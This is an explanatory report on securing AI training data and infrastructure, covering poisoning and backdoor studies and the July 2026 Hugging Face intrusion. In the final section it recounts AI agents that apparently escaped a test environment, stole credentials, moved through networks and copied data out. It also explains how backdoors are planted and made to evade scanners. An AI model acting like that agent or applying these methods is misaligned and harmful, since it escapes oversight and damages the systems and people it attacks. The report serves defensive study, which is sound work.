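# Cybersecurity of AI data and computing infrastructure in national strategies

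## What AI infrastructure consists of and who attacks it

AI infrastructure consists of the data, software, trained models, computers and expertise an organisation needs to build an AI system and keep it running. Most of it is ordinary computing equipment and files, which intruders attack the same way they attack those of a bank or a hospital. Models are more unusual because they learn their behaviour from examples, so a person who alters the examples can alter the behaviour without touching the program. Governments fund part of this infrastructure, regulate part of it and run some of their own services on it, which is why national strategies now address its protection.

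### From collected data to a running model

The model pipeline, the route from raw data to working product, is much the same for a phone app that names the bird in a photograph as for a chatbot or a system that reads X-rays. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025), a report for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, divides the data side of this pipeline into seven components: training data, testing data, models, model architectures, model weights, application programming interfaces and software development kits. The bird app needs nearly all of them, along with some things not on the list.

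For training data, the company first collects photographs labeled by species, some from its own users and some from public collections. A company building a language model does the same with text, and may well start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free archive of more than 250 billion web pages.

The company then cleans the data. Programs remove duplicates and broken files, people correct wrong labels, and the company sets some photographs aside as testing data, which the model does not see until someone measures how good it is. The cleaned set is worth more than the raw one because of the labour in it. The cleaning code and its credentials are also assets. A credential is a password, key or token that lets a person or program into a system, and a cleaning program typically needs one to read the raw photographs and write the finished set. Sherman's seven components do not include credentials,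 which is a gap because a thief with the right one can get in without breaking anything.

To train a model, engineers choose its architecture, the layout by which data flows through it, and write code with free software frameworks such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. Specialised chips run the photographs through the model repeatedly, and each pass adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, to improve its predictions. The chips, with the data centres and cloud accounts around them, are the computing capacity, or compute.

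AI infrastructure also includes research know-how. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) use the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design knowledge that make an AI system better or cheaper. They report that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A competitor who learns these methods needs less hardware to reach the same performance.

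After training, a model's weights are stored in one or more files, and anyone who copies them and has suitable chips can run the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast this with the theft of know-how. Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately, whereas a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. That person, however, can apply it to every later model.

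Finally, the company deploys the model. It loads the weights onto cloud servers and opens an application programming interface (API), through which other programs send in a photograph and get back a name. It may also give app developers a software development kit (SDK), ready-made code that sends the photographs for them. Both are software rather than data, but Sherman includes them because data enters and leaves the model through them. Sherman leaves out AI agents, on the grounds that their permissions complicate the analysis. An agent takes actions for its user, such as sending email or running code, and needs credentials to do so. A company that deploys one therefore has to protect those credentials as well as the seven components.

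Sherman's larger complaint is that policymakers focus on one component of AI at a time, and a rule written for one component can leave the others exposed. Around 2018, many policymakers in Washington thought the quantity of training data would decide who led in AI. By 2025 they were talking about model weights.

The practical half of Sherman's argument matters more for budgets. Many threats to AI data are threats to data in general, and the access controls, monitoring and encryption that standards bodies already recommend would deal with them. Sherman names two exceptions, data poisoning and backdoors. In data poisoning, an attacker plants or alters training data so that the trained model misbehaves. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger appears. Encryption prevents neither if the company itself takes in the bad data. Sherman matches components to existing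 standards and does not count incidents, so a government can learn from the argument where existing controls would work, but not how often anyone applies them.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers classify attacks by whether they compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only the people who should see something can see it, and a rival that copies the weights of a company's model violates it. Integrity means that data and systems stay as their owners intended. An attacker could violate it by adding mislabelled photographs to the training set of a bird-identification app so that the app calls every sparrow a hawk. Availability means that the system works when people need it, which an attacker prevents by taking a hospital's diagnostic model offline for a day.

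These failures differ in how quickly people notice them. An outage is obvious within minutes. Copying model weights leaves the originals in place, so the owner has to detect the copying itself. A tampered model may keep giving mostly good answers, which can hide the tampering.

Heiding and Inglis, in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *America's Endangered AI* (2026), instead sort attacks by motive. Attackers want to steal or corrupt assets such as training data and weights, disrupt services such as fraud detection and logistics, and undermine users' trust. An attack on trust does not fit neatly under any one of the engineers' properties. Heiding and Inglis think attackers especially want national leaders to doubt that AI systems will work in a crisis. A believable rumour of tampering might create that doubt as effectively as actual tampering.

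### Five grades of attacker

How much protection an asset needs depends on who might attack it. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, sorts attacks into five grades of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. The team consulted security experts when defining the grades, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reused them unchanged in 2026. RAND pairs each grade with a security level of the same number, meant to stop attacks of that grade.

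| Grade | People | Time | Budget, up to | What they start with | Who runs such operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists; skilled hackers attacking at random |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
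| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for an insider, access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, including spies | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

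The grades describe operations, and one organisation can run operations of several grades. A skilled criminal group is working at OC1 or OC2 when it sends the same fake email to ten thousand companies. Each grade includes the abilities of all the lower ones. Nevo and colleagues treat the boundaries as thresholds on a continuum, which fits the round numbers in the table.

The budget ceiling is $100,000 per person at both OC3 and OC4. However, an OC4 team is ten times larger and has the backing of a state, which gives it legal cover, the power to intercept communications, and infrastructure that earlier budgets paid for. The ceiling rises to $1 million per person at OC5.

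RAND's OC3 category covers both outside crime syndicates and insiders, such as a senior researcher who decides to sell secrets. The insider has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate but already has access. RAND groups them because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

OC4 operations are routine for the strongest states, and RAND estimates that each of these states can run more than 100 a year. That looks plausible, since American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to a 2013 *Washington Post* report cited by Nevo and colleagues. States reserve OC5 operations for the few targets they care about most.

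The grades measure attackers in people and months, which is now partly out of date because AI does some of the work. Heiding and Inglis begin with Anthropic's 2025 disclosure that Chinese operators had used its models against around 30 companies, agencies and institutions with little human involvement. If one operator with a good model can do what took several professionals in 2024, the table overstates the people, time and money that an attack of each grade requires. The order of the grades probably still holds, since states can use AI at least as well as hobbyists can, but the headcounts and dollar figures reflect 2024 conditions.

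### What a national AI strategy is

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets aims for AI, usually with funding lines, responsible agencies and planned laws. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched 205 states for such documents, counting only those that are strictly about AI and cover the whole country. A digital strategy with an AI chapter does not count, and neither does a defence ministry's AI plan, but a document titled "action plan" or "policy framework" may. Most people regard Canada's strategy, published in 2017, as the first. By the end of 2025, Faveri and Bhasin had found 95, with 30 more in preparation.

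Governments can publish a strategy without carrying it out. The OECD (2026) has a self-assessment worksheet that asks governments whether their strategy defines institutional responsibilities, timelines and monitoring, and whether it has a multi-year budget. A strategy with none of these only declares intentions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that its tally of published strategies should be read as a record of policy intent, not of progress.

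Security is a minor theme in these documents. In the 74 that Faveri and Bhasin coded, governments support national AI research in 71 and call for ethical use of AI in 68, but make national security a goal in only 15. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) gives a higher figure, 45 per cent, but it covers only about 20 strategies, and the security aims are concentrated in those of the United States, China and countries aligned with them. Faveri and Bhasin suggest their count may be low because governments put national security in separate strategies.

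Neither figure measures the protection of AI systems. The twelve objectives in *Strategic Alignment Patterns* range from economic competitiveness to environmental sustainability, and none of them is to keep AI data and models safe. Strategies that mention cybersecurity can include it under another heading. Spain's 2024 strategy, for instance, treats it, along with privacy, as part of earning public trust.

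The state can act on AI security in four roles. As a funder, it pays for research, chips and data centres. This is the most common role on paper, since 95 per cent of the strategies in *Strategic Alignment Patterns* include research funding. Stanford HAI counted 44 state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia in 2025, up from 3 in 2018. As a rule-maker, the state passes laws and backs technical standards. Regulatory frameworks appear in 75 per cent of the same strategies and standardisation in 60 per cent.

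Governments buy AI systems and cloud services, and they can refuse to buy from careless suppliers. Heiding and Inglis want Washington to award federal contracts only to companies that require several employees to jointly approve any access to critical model weights. But the government's leverage as a customer is limited. Stanford HAI estimates that American public spending on AI contracts and grants totaled about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, compared with $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone. With that much private money available, a company can afford to lose a government contract.

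States defend companies by warning them about threats, helping them after a breach and trying to deter attackers. After the 2018 breach at the health group SingHealth, for example, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency coordinated the response across government and sent technical staff and resources into the health sector. But states are also the ones that carry out OC4 and OC5 operations, so a government that defends its own AI companies may be running operations against another country's.

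### Security of AI and AI for security

A government may use a heading such as "AI and cybersecurity" for either of two different jobs. Security of AI means protecting AI data, models and the computers that run them, while AI for security means using AI tools to defend something else. If an electricity company uses a model to balance the load on its grid, keeping intruders from tampering with that model is security of AI. Using a model to look for suspicious logins on the company's office network is AI for security.

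The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical guidance that many organisations follow, separates three tasks in the preliminary draft of its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). "Secure" means protecting AI systems, "Defend" means using AI in cyber defence, and "Thwart" means stopping attackers who use AI. NIST lists threat detection and automated incident response among the opportunities under Defend.

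NIST draws the areas as overlapping circles. They overlap because a company that uses AI for security also has to secure that AI. A model that detects suspicious logins, for example, has its own training data, weights and credentials, and an intruder who corrupts it can keep the company from noticing an attack.

Confusing AI for security with the security of AI leads to misdirected budgets. A government can spend an entire "AI security" programme on tools that detect attacks on its ministries without making the national supercomputer any safer. The quickest way to check such a programme is to look at what the money protects. A programme that protects a ministry's email is AI for security, whatever its title.

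## Poisoned and tampered training data

Most of the text used to train a language model comes from websites the developer does not control. Anyone who can post on those sites can change the text before the developer collects it, so an attacker can alter training data without breaking into the developer's systems. Developers can try to keep bad data out or look for its effects in the finished model, but neither approach works reliably yet.

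### How outsiders reach a web-scale dataset

Some web-scale datasets list web addresses instead of storing the content. LAION-5B, a popular image dataset, has five billion addresses with a caption for each picture. A company that wants the pictures has to download them itself, perhaps years after the maintainers made the list. Other datasets are snapshots, which are published copies of a set of pages. Wikipedia produces one twice a month, and Common Crawl publishes a new crawl of roughly 2 billion pages every month.

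Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that outsiders could tamper with both kinds. Web addresses expire, and whoever buys one controls the picture that later downloaders receive. The team could have taken over 0.01 per cent of the images in LAION-400M, an earlier dataset of the same type, for $60. Wikipedia's volunteers usually revert vandalism quickly, but a bad edit that is live when the snapshot is taken stays in it. The team estimated that 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia was exposed in this way. They changed no data themselves, and they found no signs that anyone had already exploited expired addresses in the two image lists they searched.

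A general crawl gives an attacker less control, because outsiders do not know which pages the crawler will visit or which ones the developer will keep. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated the chance that an outsider could get text into training data through a page's comment section. The study ran 181,857 pages from Common Crawl through the tools used to build Dolma 3, an open training set for language models. A comment gets through only if the page has a comment section (3.4 per cent did), the comment survives the step that strips a page down to plain text (71.9 per cent), and the page passes the filters for format, language and quality (5.5 per cent). Multiplying these rates gives an overall chance of 0.13 per cent.

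Wikipedia makes up 0.067 per cent of Dolma 3's documents, and comments could in principle affect about twice as many. But an attacker would have to comment on every page that has a comment section to reach that many. Graf and colleagues simulated the comments and never posted on a real site, and some of the sites they counted may block automated posting, so the true figure is probably lower.

Whether text on a web page enters Common Crawl's archive depends largely on how the page is built. Common Crawl stores the raw page without running the JavaScript that many sites use to load their content, which is why Graf and colleagues found that text in automated advertisements never reaches the archive. The same limitation blunted a real influence campaign. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found that the archived pages of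 Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms that republishes state media, were mostly empty shells.

Common Crawl held 37 English articles from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Their presence in the crawl does not show that any model learned from them, because developers filter the crawl before training. DFRLab tested older material by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model, the openings of known articles and checking whether it could finish them. The model reproduced an article by the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word, but nothing from a different Russian operation that had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. DFRLab concludes that training data is already compromised, but its test supports only the claim that text from a state propaganda outlet got into at least one model.

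### The 250-document result

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether poisoning should be measured as a share of the training data. Researchers used to measure it that way, which implied that larger models were safer, because 0.1 per cent of an enormous dataset is more text than most attackers could plant.

The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents to this text that taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of clean text, and ran every set-up three times, for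 a total of 72 models.

Inserting 100 poisoned documents did not create the backdoor, but 250 did at every model size tested. The team scored the output by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text looks, and treated a rise of 50 as a successful attack. By the end of training, perplexity had risen by over 200.

The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. They made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's 260 billion. The attack worked about equally well on both models, although the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller in the largest.

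Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they planted poisoned examples in fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning is a shorter stage after the main training (pretraining), when developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

The gibberish backdoor is harmless, and the team chose it because they could measure it without further training. A model would have to learn something more complicated to leak files or run a malicious command. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises this objection, arguing that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, which is small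 next to a frontier model, and two 2026 follow-ups that also trained models from scratch stopped at 4 billion and 1.3 billion. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed flat over a twentyfold range of model sizes, so it may well stay flat for larger models, but that is an extrapolation.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Models are usually fine-tuned before deployment, so a planted behaviour has to survive fine-tuning to cause harm. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* by poisoning 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data and then fine-tuning the models on clean examples. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect, and the one designed to make models output gibberish did so even at 0.001 per cent. The fourth, which was meant to stop models from refusing harmful requests, did not persist.

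The most worrying result comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), which tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining could make AI agents run a harmful command on a user's computer. The researchers poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text and kept all three later training stages clean. They then gave each agent every test request 32 times and counted a success if the harmful command appeared at least once. This is a lenient measure, though a deployed agent does meet the same situation many times.

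By that count, the 4-billion-parameter agent failed on 92.7 per cent of requests when the trigger was ordinary text in the user's own request, and on 10.5 per cent when it was an odd string that an outsider had to place in front of the agent. Larger models failed more often. With the ordinary trigger, the failure rate rose from 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent at 4 billion.

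Hu and colleagues also tested a much smaller dose of 2,500 poisoned documents with the odd-string trigger. In a single training run, the agent gave the harmful command on 1.4 per cent of requests. Souly and colleagues needed only a tenth as many documents to produce gibberish, and the effect was far stronger. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but it seems to take many more poisoned documents to make a model act harmfully than to make it produce gibberish.

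In other experiments, further training on clean data weakened or deactivated the poisoning. Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then fine-tuned the models on clean data. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 per cent of the induced bias, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept under 15 per cent. Larger models therefore lost more of the bias in these tests, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), one round of clean training on human preferences deactivated a backdoor introduced during fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues found that another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, faded slowly as they continued pretraining on clean text.

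The results may disagree because Graf and colleagues planted a general preference with no trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning covers ordinary questions, so it may remove such a preference, but it does not affect behavior tied to a trigger that is absent from the fine-tuning data. This cannot be the full explanation, because a planted preference of the same kind survived in Zhang and colleagues' models. Until somebody runs the same planted data through both pipelines at the same sizes, developers should not count on later training to remove the effects of poisoning.

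### Sources, hashes, signatures and provenance

The first defence is to use data from sources the developer has reason to trust. A hospital can do this by training a model on its own scans, but developers of large language models mostly cannot, because there is not enough vetted text. Common Crawl supplies 97 per cent of the documents available in Dolma 3 and all the documents in two other widely used open datasets. Carlini and colleagues point out that such a crawl has no trusted original to compare against and no curator who could spot a malicious edit.

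Wikipedia does have volunteers who spot malicious edits, so the remedy is to give them more time. Carlini and colleagues estimate that holding each snapshot for a day and applying moderators' corrections before releasing it would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50 per cent, with a five-minute window, to 90 per cent.

The usual defence for lists of web addresses is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same code, and even the smallest change gives a different one. Under SHA-256, a common standard, the code for "hello" starts with 2cf24dba and the code for "Hello" starts with 185f8db3.

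Suppose the maintainers of a list of bird photographs record the SHA-256 hash of each photograph on the day they collect it. Five years later, a company downloads the photographs, recomputes the hashes and discards every file whose hash has changed. This is what might happen to four of the files.

| Photograph | What happened to it | Hash | Company's action | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow 1 | Nothing | Matches | Keeps it | Yes |
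| Sparrow 2 | A stranger bought the expired address and put up a hawk | Differs | Discards it | Yes |
| Sparrow 3 | The website shrank the file so that it loads faster | Differs | Discards it | No |
| Sparrow 4 | It was already a hawk when the maintainers hashed it | Matches | Keeps it | No |

Checking images against their original hashes can discard a large share of a dataset even when there is no sign of tampering. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images, and they downloaded it again in 2023. By then 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62 per cent of the available images, although the team had searched the dataset for tampering and found no sign of it. Some hashes ignore small changes to an image, but an attacker can design an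 image to fool them.

Sparrow 4 is a failure that hashing cannot fix. A hash can show that a file has not changed since it was hashed, but not whether the file was good to begin with. This limitation accounts for nearly all of the problem with web crawls, because the planted comment or propaganda article is already on the page when the crawler arrives.

Hashes also work only if someone checks them. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, those of six datasets published SHA-256 hashes, and the researchers added hash checking as an option in the most popular download tool. But two older face datasets had always included hashes, and most of the popular scripts for downloading them did not check the hashes. Three large datasets released after the warning had no hashes.

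An intruder who can replace the files on a server may be able to replace the list of hashes too. To guard against this, the publisher can add a digital signature to the list using a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm that the list came from the publisher and has not been changed. Publishers can sign model files in the same way. A signature on Sparrow 4 would be valid despite the bad photograph, because the maintainers would have signed it in good faith. Someone who stole the secret key could also produce valid signatures for altered files.

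Provenance records go further and log where each item came from and who changed it. They are most useful after a company learns that a source was bad, because they show which of its models trained on that source. They do not show whether an item is true or safe. Most web text has little to record beyond an address and a date, so its provenance may only support cruder measures. Graf and colleagues, for example, suggest that developers give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in.

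### Filtering the data and testing the model

Developers already filter web text heavily for quality, removing spam, broken pages and text in the wrong language, but a well-written malicious document passes. Graf and colleagues found that pages with planted comments got through the filters about as often as pages with natural ones, at 5.5 per cent compared with 7.2 per cent.

A filter aimed at poison has to catch nearly all of it. If an attacker plants 2,500 documents and 250 are enough, a filter that removes 85 per cent still lets through 375. False alarms matter less, because clean text is abundant. Hu and colleagues doubt that filters can catch enough, since their own planted documents read like ordinary text. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) reports a test of several ready-made scanners on prompts used to attack models that handle both text and images. One scanner flagged 70 per cent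 of the triggers that relied on look-alike letters, but none caught more than a few of the triggers made from inserted words.

A developer can have another model rewrite all the training documents, instead of choosing which to drop, in the hope of removing any planted text. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes this as a defence. Graf and colleagues tested rewriting on several kinds of planted text and found that it removed the crude ones, such as strings meant to cause gibberish. About two-thirds of the planted false claims survived with their meaning intact, which is unsurprising because a good rewrite preserves meaning.

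Testing the trained model is the last chance to catch a backdoor before release, but standard tests do not reveal one. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues built averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean model.

Specialised scanners are better at detecting backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one that relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the data used to plant the backdoor. The scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of what it has memorised, then checks which fragments change its behaviour in ways typical of a trigger. Microsoft reports that it worked, with few false alarms, on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers with only API access cannot use it. It works best when the backdoor always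 produces the same response.

The scanner may find little outside those conditions. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the scanner's basic premise, that a poisoned model will reveal its trigger when sampled freely. The backdoor was triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and only one of 512 random outputs was related to that trigger.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a method that looks for a backdoor's trigger in a model's weights without running the model. The method found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When Khilar adapted the backdoors to evade it, detection fell to 0 of 16, and the backdoors worked as well as before. Scanners usually have this weakness, so a clean scan should be treated as stronger evidence against tampering by a careless attacker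 than against tampering by a state.

A backdoor is hard to remove even after it is found. *Be Kind, Rewrite* describes reliable removal from deployed models as an unsolved problem, and DFRLab considers full retraining the only fix once poisoned data has affected a model's weights. The remaining option is to limit what the model can do. Hu and colleagues recommend giving an agent few permissions and having a person approve risky commands. These measures work whatever the trigger is, because the agent still has to run a harmful command to do damage.

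### The 2025 guidance from the NSA and allied agencies

Governments have turned part of this into advice. The main document is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued in May 2025 with the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is voluntary and is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

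The agencies organise it around three risks. The first, the data supply chain, covers data that outsiders collect or curate, including the expired addresses and Wikipedia edits that Carlini and colleagues described. The second is maliciously modified data. The third is data drift, which can happen without an attacker when the world changes and the data a model receives in use stops resembling its training data.

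They then recommend ten practices.

| Practice | What it involves | Mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reliable sources and provenance | Authoritative data, with a signed log that users can add to but not edit | Integrity |
| 2. Integrity checks | Hashes for data in storage and in transit | Integrity |
| 3. Digital signatures | A signature on the original data and on each revision | Integrity |
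| 4. Trusted infrastructure | Isolated processing, and networks that verify every request | Both |
| 5. Classification and access control | Labels for sensitivity, and limits on who can reach the data | Both |
| 6. Encryption | AES-256 or a comparable standard | Confidentiality |
| 7. Secure storage | Certified storage devices | Confidentiality |
| 8. Privacy techniques | Masking personal details, adding statistical noise, training without pooling data | Confidentiality |
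| 9. Secure deletion | Wiping drives before reuse | Confidentiality |
| 10. Regular risk assessment | Repeated reviews against standard frameworks | Both |

Only the second practice has a measured result against poisoning. Carlini and colleagues found that hashes stopped every later change but also rejected most of the surviving images. The agencies report no tests of signatures or provenance records for training data. Both rely on sound cryptography, so there is little doubt that they detect tampering after signing. It is not known how much poisoning happens after signing, but for web text it is probably very little. Decades of evidence support encryption, but only for keeping data secret.

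The list suits an organisation that holds its own data much better than one that scrapes the web. A power company with ten years of sensor readings has controlled them from the start, so hashes, signatures and access limits protect them against nearly everyone except the people who record them. The agencies call filtering web-crawled data a "best-effort endeavor" and advise organisations not to use such data yet if they cannot check it properly.

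Two pieces of the advice look weak in light of later experiments. The agencies suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples so that the model forgets them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues showed that extra clean data made almost no difference, at least when it was mixed in with the poisoned data. The agencies also suggest treating a slow decline in accuracy as a sign of drift and a sudden one as a sign of an attack. That may work against someone trying to wreck a model, but a backdoor causes no decline until someone triggers it.

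## Intrusion through the systems that process data

A dataset can harm the computer that opens it, even before a model is trained on poisoned data, because programs that read datasets sometimes follow instructions inside the files. In July 2026 an intruder got into the AI company Hugging Face this way.

### How a file can attack the program that reads it

Many tools let a dataset's author specify how a program should read the data. The most direct way is to include a loading script with the dataset. The script runs on the user's computer and can do anything the user's own programs can do, including actions unrelated to loading data.

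A dataset can also come with a configuration file that specifies where the data files are and how to read them. Some loaders treat this file as a template with blanks to fill in, such as a date in a file name. If the loader evaluates the contents of the blanks as code, an attacker can write a program there and the loader will run it. Security engineers call this template injection.

Some attacks need no code. HDF5 is a file format that scientists and engineers use for large tables of numbers, and some AI developers use it for datasets and models. An HDF5 file can hold the numbers itself or give the location of another file that holds them, so a laboratory can describe its recordings without copying them. If the company with the bird app accepts photographs in HDF5 and shows a preview of each upload, a stranger could upload a file that gives the server's password file as the location of its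 pixels. The preview program, which has permission to open the password file, would then show the stranger its contents.

*HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident*, a post by the HDF Group, which maintains the format, calls this a "confused deputy" problem. The stranger isn't allowed to read the password file, but the preview program is, and the stranger tricks the program into reading it. HDF5 has had the feature since version 1.0.0.

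People disagree about whether the feature is a flaw. Heber (2026), the HDF Group's executive director, says that it behaved as documented, that HDF5 did not run the attacker's code, and that Hugging Face fixed the problem by changing its own software. A speaker at the Black Hat security conference nevertheless called it an HDF5 vulnerability, and the group disputed this in *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability*.

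The HDF Group has a good case, since the program that opens the file holds the permissions and its operator can limit them. But leaving each program to protect itself has already failed once. In February 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1669* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, recorded a high-severity file-reading flaw involving the same feature in Keras, a popular library for building models. The Keras developers' fix missed a related HDF5 feature that can also point to other files. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12480* (2026) recorded that gap on 1 July, eight days before the intrusion at Hugging Face began.

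A setting in HDF5 itself that blocked all external references would protect every program that turned it on. Heber supports adding one, and The HDF Group's *HDF5 beyond the file* (2026), which summarises a security audit of the format, lists it among proposals that nobody has yet implemented.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts models and datasets that other people upload, so its data-processing machines, called workers, routinely open files from strangers. The company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and published a fuller timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reported, based on OpenAI's statement, that the intruder was a set of OpenAI models that had left a test environment.

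Investigators recovered 17,613 actions by the AI agent, the first at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT company noze, breaks them down by day.

| Day | Recorded actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up a channel for commands |
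| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Looking around |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through clusters and the internal network |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials and reaching source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

Saturday's total averages more than five actions a minute over 24 hours. Many of the actions were clumsy. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, notes that the agent repeated steps that had already succeeded and followed skilled moves with malformed commands. Such mistakes matter little to an attacker that can easily try thousands of things.

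### Where the chain could have broken

The agent first tried to make a worker fetch data from an internal network address. According to Elastic, this failed because the loader accepted web addresses only from an approved list. The list did not restrict access to files on the worker itself, so the agent uploaded HDF5 files that pointed to them. The worker returned its source code and its environment (the settings a program receives when it starts), which included passwords and tokens.

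An isolated worker would have exposed almost nothing at this point. If a service opens each dataset in a temporary container that holds that dataset and no secrets, a reference to a local file can't reach anything useful to an attacker. The HDF Group also advises services to reject external references unless they need them, and to list the references in a file without following them.

The agent then used template injection to run its own code on the worker. Isolation would have limited the damage here too, provided the container had no route to the company's other systems. Hugging Face has since closed both paths the agent used to get in.

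The workers ran on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a cluster of machines. The agent used its worker to gain administrator control of the underlying machine, then collected credentials for the cloud and the clusters. Minimal permissions would have stopped this step, because a program that converts datasets does not need to start containers with access to the whole machine or request the machine's own credentials from the cloud platform. noze reports that Hugging Face blocked workers' access to the cloud service that issues those credentials only after the incident. The company also tightened the rules on what its clusters will run.

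Credentials allowed the intruder to move from the first compromised machine to others on the network, a process called lateral movement. On Saturday evening, the agent used a stolen credential for a shared account that had full administrator rights on several clusters because of a set-up error. A review of the list of administrator accounts could have found the error. With narrower rights, the theft would have exposed little beyond what the account needed for its job.

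The agent also read a store of 136 keys, including a reusable one for the company's private network, which runs on Tailscale software. Tailscale says the agent used this key to enrol 181 machines on the network, while noze describes the 181 as devices the agent reached. Tailscale found no flaw in its own software and argues that neither the store nor the reusable key should have existed. It recommends a vault that issues only short-lived credentials, or a proxy that adds the credential to each request so that the program making the request never holds it.

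Tailscale, which sells a proxy of this kind, claims that it would have kept the 136 keys safe. The claim is partly a sales pitch, but the reasoning is sound because an intruder cannot copy a key from a program that does not have it. An intruder who controls the program can still send requests through the proxy, but loses that access when the company shuts the program down. Short-lived credentials have a similar benefit, since a stolen one soon stops working. Tailscale concedes that such vaults take a lot of work to set up, which is why many companies do without them.

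Limits on outgoing traffic would have made it harder to control the agent and remove the stolen data. The agent received commands and sent out results through ordinary public websites, including datasets on Hugging Face's own platform. Filters that block suspicious addresses do little against this because these sites have good reputations. A worker needs a short list of permitted destinations, and Hugging Face's list could not include its whole public site. When the company's systems blocked direct outgoing connections, the agent relayed its traffic through an app that somebody had published on that site.

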